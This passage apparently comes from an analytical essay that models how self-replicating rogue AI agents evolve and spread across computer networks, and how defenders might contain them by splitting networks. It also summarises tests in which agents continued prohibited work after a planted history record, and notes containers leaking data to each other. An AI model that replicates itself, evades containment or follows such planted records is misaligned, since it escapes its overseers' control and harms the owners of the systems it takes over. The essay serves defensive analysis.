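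A variant's advantage could differ between networks, for example because some have better hardware. Suppose it copies 20% faster than the residents in half of the 100 closed networks and no faster in the others. Its average advantage is still 10%, and its chance of takeover barely changes, at 8.8%. It would fill the 50 favourable networks in about 10,000 generations. But a copy that reaches one of the other networks has only a 1% chance of taking it over, so the variant would need roughly another 80,000 generations to replace the residents in all 50 of them.

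*Fixation probability in spatially changing environments* finds, however, that differences between clusters can significantly raise a variant's odds of takeover when migration is very rare. In *Probability of Fixation in a Heterogeneous Environment*, Whitlock and Gomulkiewicz (2005) tested several approximations of these odds against simulations in which conditions varied between clusters. Existing approximations were highly accurate at very low and very high migration rates, but none was accurate in all the cases they studied.

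### Splitting a network as a defence

A defender who cannot remove all the agents might still cut most of the links between their hosts. If this split a well-mixed population into 100 nearly closed networks, a variant with r = 1.1 would need about a year to take over in the fast case, instead of a week. With the ten-day median detection time that Air and colleagues cite, the defender would have a good chance of finding the variant before it spread far.

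The rate at which copies leave each network affects the spread more than the number of networks does. At the same rate, a split into 100 networks delays the spread twice as long as a split into ten, because the delay depends on the logarithm of the number of networks. Reducing the rate from one copy every 100 generations to one every 1,000 makes the delay ten times as long.

The delay gives other variants time to appear. If one copy in a million mutates in each generation into a variant with r = 1.1, a successful variant arises somewhere in the population about every 1,100 generations. In a well-mixed population, the first would usually take over before a rival arose, with an average of 0.08 rivals per takeover. Among the isolated servers, four or five rivals would arise in networks that the first variant had not yet reached. If they all copied equally fast, one could displace the others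 only by drift, which would take around a million generations. A defender who relied on one variant's signature would then miss the others.

A single overlooked link can undo most of the benefit. Suppose the defender cuts 10,000 well-mixed hosts into two halves, but one link still carries copies in both directions:

| Copies crossing each way | Generations for a takeover of both halves |
|---|---|
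| No cut | 184 |
| One per generation | 270 |
| One every ten generations | 370 |
| One every 100 generations | 1,400 |
| None | Never |

When one copy per generation crosses the link, or one new copy in 5,000, takeover takes only about 50% longer than without the cut. The variant's chance of taking over stays at 9.1% as long as the flow is balanced. If the link works in only one direction, the chance falls to about 4.5%, because a variant that starts in the receiving half can never reach the other half.

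If 100 networks are fully closed, reconnecting two of them lets a variant spread to at most 200 hosts, while connecting them all to a shared server cluster lets it spread to all 10,000. If the cluster sends one copy to each network and receives one from each every 100 generations, a variant reaches the cluster after an average of 1,100 generations and the last network after about 7,000. Random transfers take 10,000 generations, because a single network then sends out only a hundredth as many copies as the shared cluster does.

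### Networks too small to grow

In these calculations, the agents keep every host occupied however much the defender divides them. But smaller groups might be unable to keep themselves going. In Crawley and Tanaka's model, agents work together on each attempt to gain new machines, and larger groups succeed more often. A group of N agents changes over each attempt in proportion to

κ × p(N) − μ,

where p(N) is the chance of success, κ the number of new agents per existing agent after a success, and μ the share of agents lost in the meantime. The group shrinks if p(N) is below μ/κ and grows if it is above. Ecologists call such a minimum size for growth a strong Allee effect.

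In the main example, 16 agents succeed in 10% of attempts, and each doubling of the group reduces the failure rate by about 2.4%. A group needs a 20% success rate to grow, which takes at least 463 agents. A single group of 10,000 succeeds 28% of the time and grows. Ten groups of 1,000 would each succeed 22% of the time and also grow, while 100 groups of 100 would each succeed 16% of the time and shrink. In this example, splitting the network into small enough groups would eliminate the population, whichever variant was ahead.

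The benefit depends heavily on how much agents gain from working together. Crawley and Tanaka fitted their curve to OpenAI's results for teams of one, four and 16 agents that had to exploit known software flaws. With the example's other numbers unchanged, the fitted gains give a minimum size of about 88 to 1,800 agents, depending on how much reasoning the agents did. At the lower end, even networks of 100 would grow. Each fit uses only three data points, from a task that did not involve replication. Crawley and Tanaka present the theory as a toy model that does not show whether any current population is near a threshold.

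Splitting can also backfire. In another version of the model, agents in large groups get in each other's way, and only groups of between about 760 and 2,600 agents grow. A population of 10,000 would shrink if left whole but grow if split into ten separate groups of 1,000. Crawley and Tanaka point out that this happens only if the agents cannot avoid congestion by dividing into smaller teams themselves.

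The threshold applies to agents that share work, so a defender would have to cut message links as well as copying links. Agents in 100 closed networks might keep working as a single group if they could all still post to one public website.

### Growth into empty hosts

All the takeover times assume a full population, but a new population of agents would start with plenty of empty hosts. Variants would not have to displace other agents, and most early losses would disappear.

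Suppose a variant with r = 1.1 arises when there are 100 agents and 9,900 empty hosts. Residents make one copy per generation, copies skip occupied machines, and no machine fails. The hosts fill up in about 4.6 generations. In that time, the variant grows from one copy to an average of 158, or from 1% to 1.6% of the population. Its share rises only slightly because the hosts fill up before its faster copying can give it a large advantage.

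The early start greatly improves the variant's odds of taking over. If copies begin to evict each other once the hosts are full, a variant that already has 158 copies has less than one chance in a million of dying out, and it takes over in about 130 generations. A variant that first appears in the full population has a 9.1% chance of taking over. If agents never evict each other, the early variant's share stays at 1.6% until hosts fall vacant.

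The objection that agents would not need to compete therefore holds only for the first days of an outbreak. Early growth determines which variants become common enough to be safe from dying out by chance, and competition over occupied hosts then determines which of them takes over.

### Improvements that travel by message

Agents that exchange messages, as OpenAI's agents did on the board METR described, could adopt a useful change without anyone copying an agent. In related work, Wu and colleagues tested how readily an agent continues harmful work that another agent appears to have begun.

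Wu and colleagues gave agents 20 tasks in a closed test environment. In some runs, they inserted a record of unfinished, prohibited work, written by a modified Qwen model, into the agent's history and told it to continue. Across four model set-ups, agents took prohibited actions in 0% to 5% of normal tasks and in 40% to 95% of tasks with the inserted record. When asked directly for the same harmful result, agents took prohibited actions less often than with the inserted record, by 5 to 45 percentage points. Wu and colleagues also showed that two supposedly separate containers, started with the default settings of a common agent tool, could exchange data over a shared network.

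Neither test shows a behaviour spreading by itself from agent to agent, and the inserted records may be more persuasive than a message because they looked like the agent's own past work. But even at the lowest adoption rate, 40%, limiting copying between networks would do little to slow the spread of a useful change. Suppose each of the 100 closed networks sends one message per generation to a random other network, which adopts the change 40% of the time and then spreads it among its own agents. The change reaches all 100 networks in about 23 generations, compared with 10,000 for a variant that has to copy itself there.

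If residents adopt the change through messages, the change takes over but the variant it came from does not, because residents keep their own weights, instructions and goals. Selection would still act on traits that agents cannot send in messages, such as better weights when the files are too large. It could also act on the messages themselves, since the messages that agents forward most readily would become common even if they did not help agents copy faster.

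### Error checks and coordinated residents

Agents could compare each new copy with its original and delete any that differed. This would make variants appear less often, but it wouldn't change how likely the undetected ones were to succeed or how fast they spread. At one change per million copies, checks that caught 99% of changes would lengthen the wait for a successful variant from 1,100 generations to 110,000.

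The layout would then matter much less to the pace of evolution. Without checks, the wait and the takeover together last about 1,300 generations in a well-mixed population and 11,000 among isolated servers, leaving aside competition between variants. With checks, they last about 110,000 and 120,000 generations, respectively. Isolation therefore slows the sequence of takeovers ninefold without checks, but by only 9% with them.

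Checks work best against accidental errors. They do not stop an agent from editing its own files and then making perfect copies of the edited version. If checking also slows copying by 2%, an agent that skips it has about a 2% chance of taking over a well-mixed population, and its descendants would pass on any later errors. Agents could prevent this only if they also refused to run next to unchecked copies and removed those copies.

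Residents that coordinated in this way would resemble Pecho and colleagues' replacers, which do not replace their own type when a host running another type is within reach. By their formula, a replacer that copies 10% faster has practically no chance of taking over a well-mixed network of 100 resident replacers, but a 0.3% chance in a network of ten. Dividing the population into very small networks would therefore weaken the residents' defence against newcomers. Agents might also agree to copy slowly, but such an agreement lasts only where an agent that breaks it harms its own cluster.

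### A new model from outside

The models of gradual takeover assume that variants arise within the population. A new AI model could instead arrive from outside, in many copies at once, with abilities that no resident has. *AI 2027 – Rogue Replication Timeline* (Ånestrand, 2025) describes such an event in a branch of *AI 2027*, a fictional forecast of AI development. The scenario begins in mid-2026 with the open release of a model that can replicate by itself. By November, about 100,000 rogue agents are running.

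Early in 2027, people leak Agent-2, a stronger fictional model, and sell access to it. It soon replaces most of the existing rogue agents, and the rogue population grows to about one million by April and 1.7 million by mid-2027. A reply in the comments on the LessWrong version of the *Timeline* suggests a limit of a few million, because Agent-2 is too large to run in greater numbers. No rogue population on this scale was publicly known in autumn 2026. *What if Agent-4 breaks out* compares several such scenarios but explicitly does not judge which is most plausible.

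The replacement in the scenario does not require any evictions. If all 900,000 agents added by April ran Agent-2 and every older agent survived, Agent-2 would still make up 90% of the total. Selection also explains only part of the mix of goals. Ånestrand has 70% of the first rogue agents pursue money, both because the people who release them supply more starting resources and because focusing only on income lets them multiply more efficiently. Only the second reason is a difference in copying speed that their descendants would inherit.

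New models may also bring much larger advantages than the 10% in the running example. In the tests by Air and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.6 installed a working copy of a Qwen model five times as often as Opus 4.5, released three months earlier. Neither model was copying itself. A single copy that spread five times as fast as the residents would have an 80% chance of taking over a well-mixed population and, if it succeeded, would need only about 14 generations.

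Many simultaneous arrivals would also weaken the protection from isolation. Suppose a software supplier unknowingly delivers ten copies of a new type with r = 1.1 to each of the 100 closed networks. The new type has a 61% chance of taking over each network, so it would hold about 61 of them within 100 generations. It would then need rare transfers between networks to take over the other 39, and would take roughly 4,500 generations to take over the last one.

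How much gradual selection matters therefore depends partly on how often outsiders arrive. If a much better model appeared every three months, about 2,400 generations would pass between releases in the fast case. In that time, a variant with a 10% advantage could take over a well-mixed population several times, but it would be confined to a few of the isolated networks. In the slow case, only 13 generations would pass, and the next model would arrive before such a variant had spread far in any setting except the botnet with an installing server.
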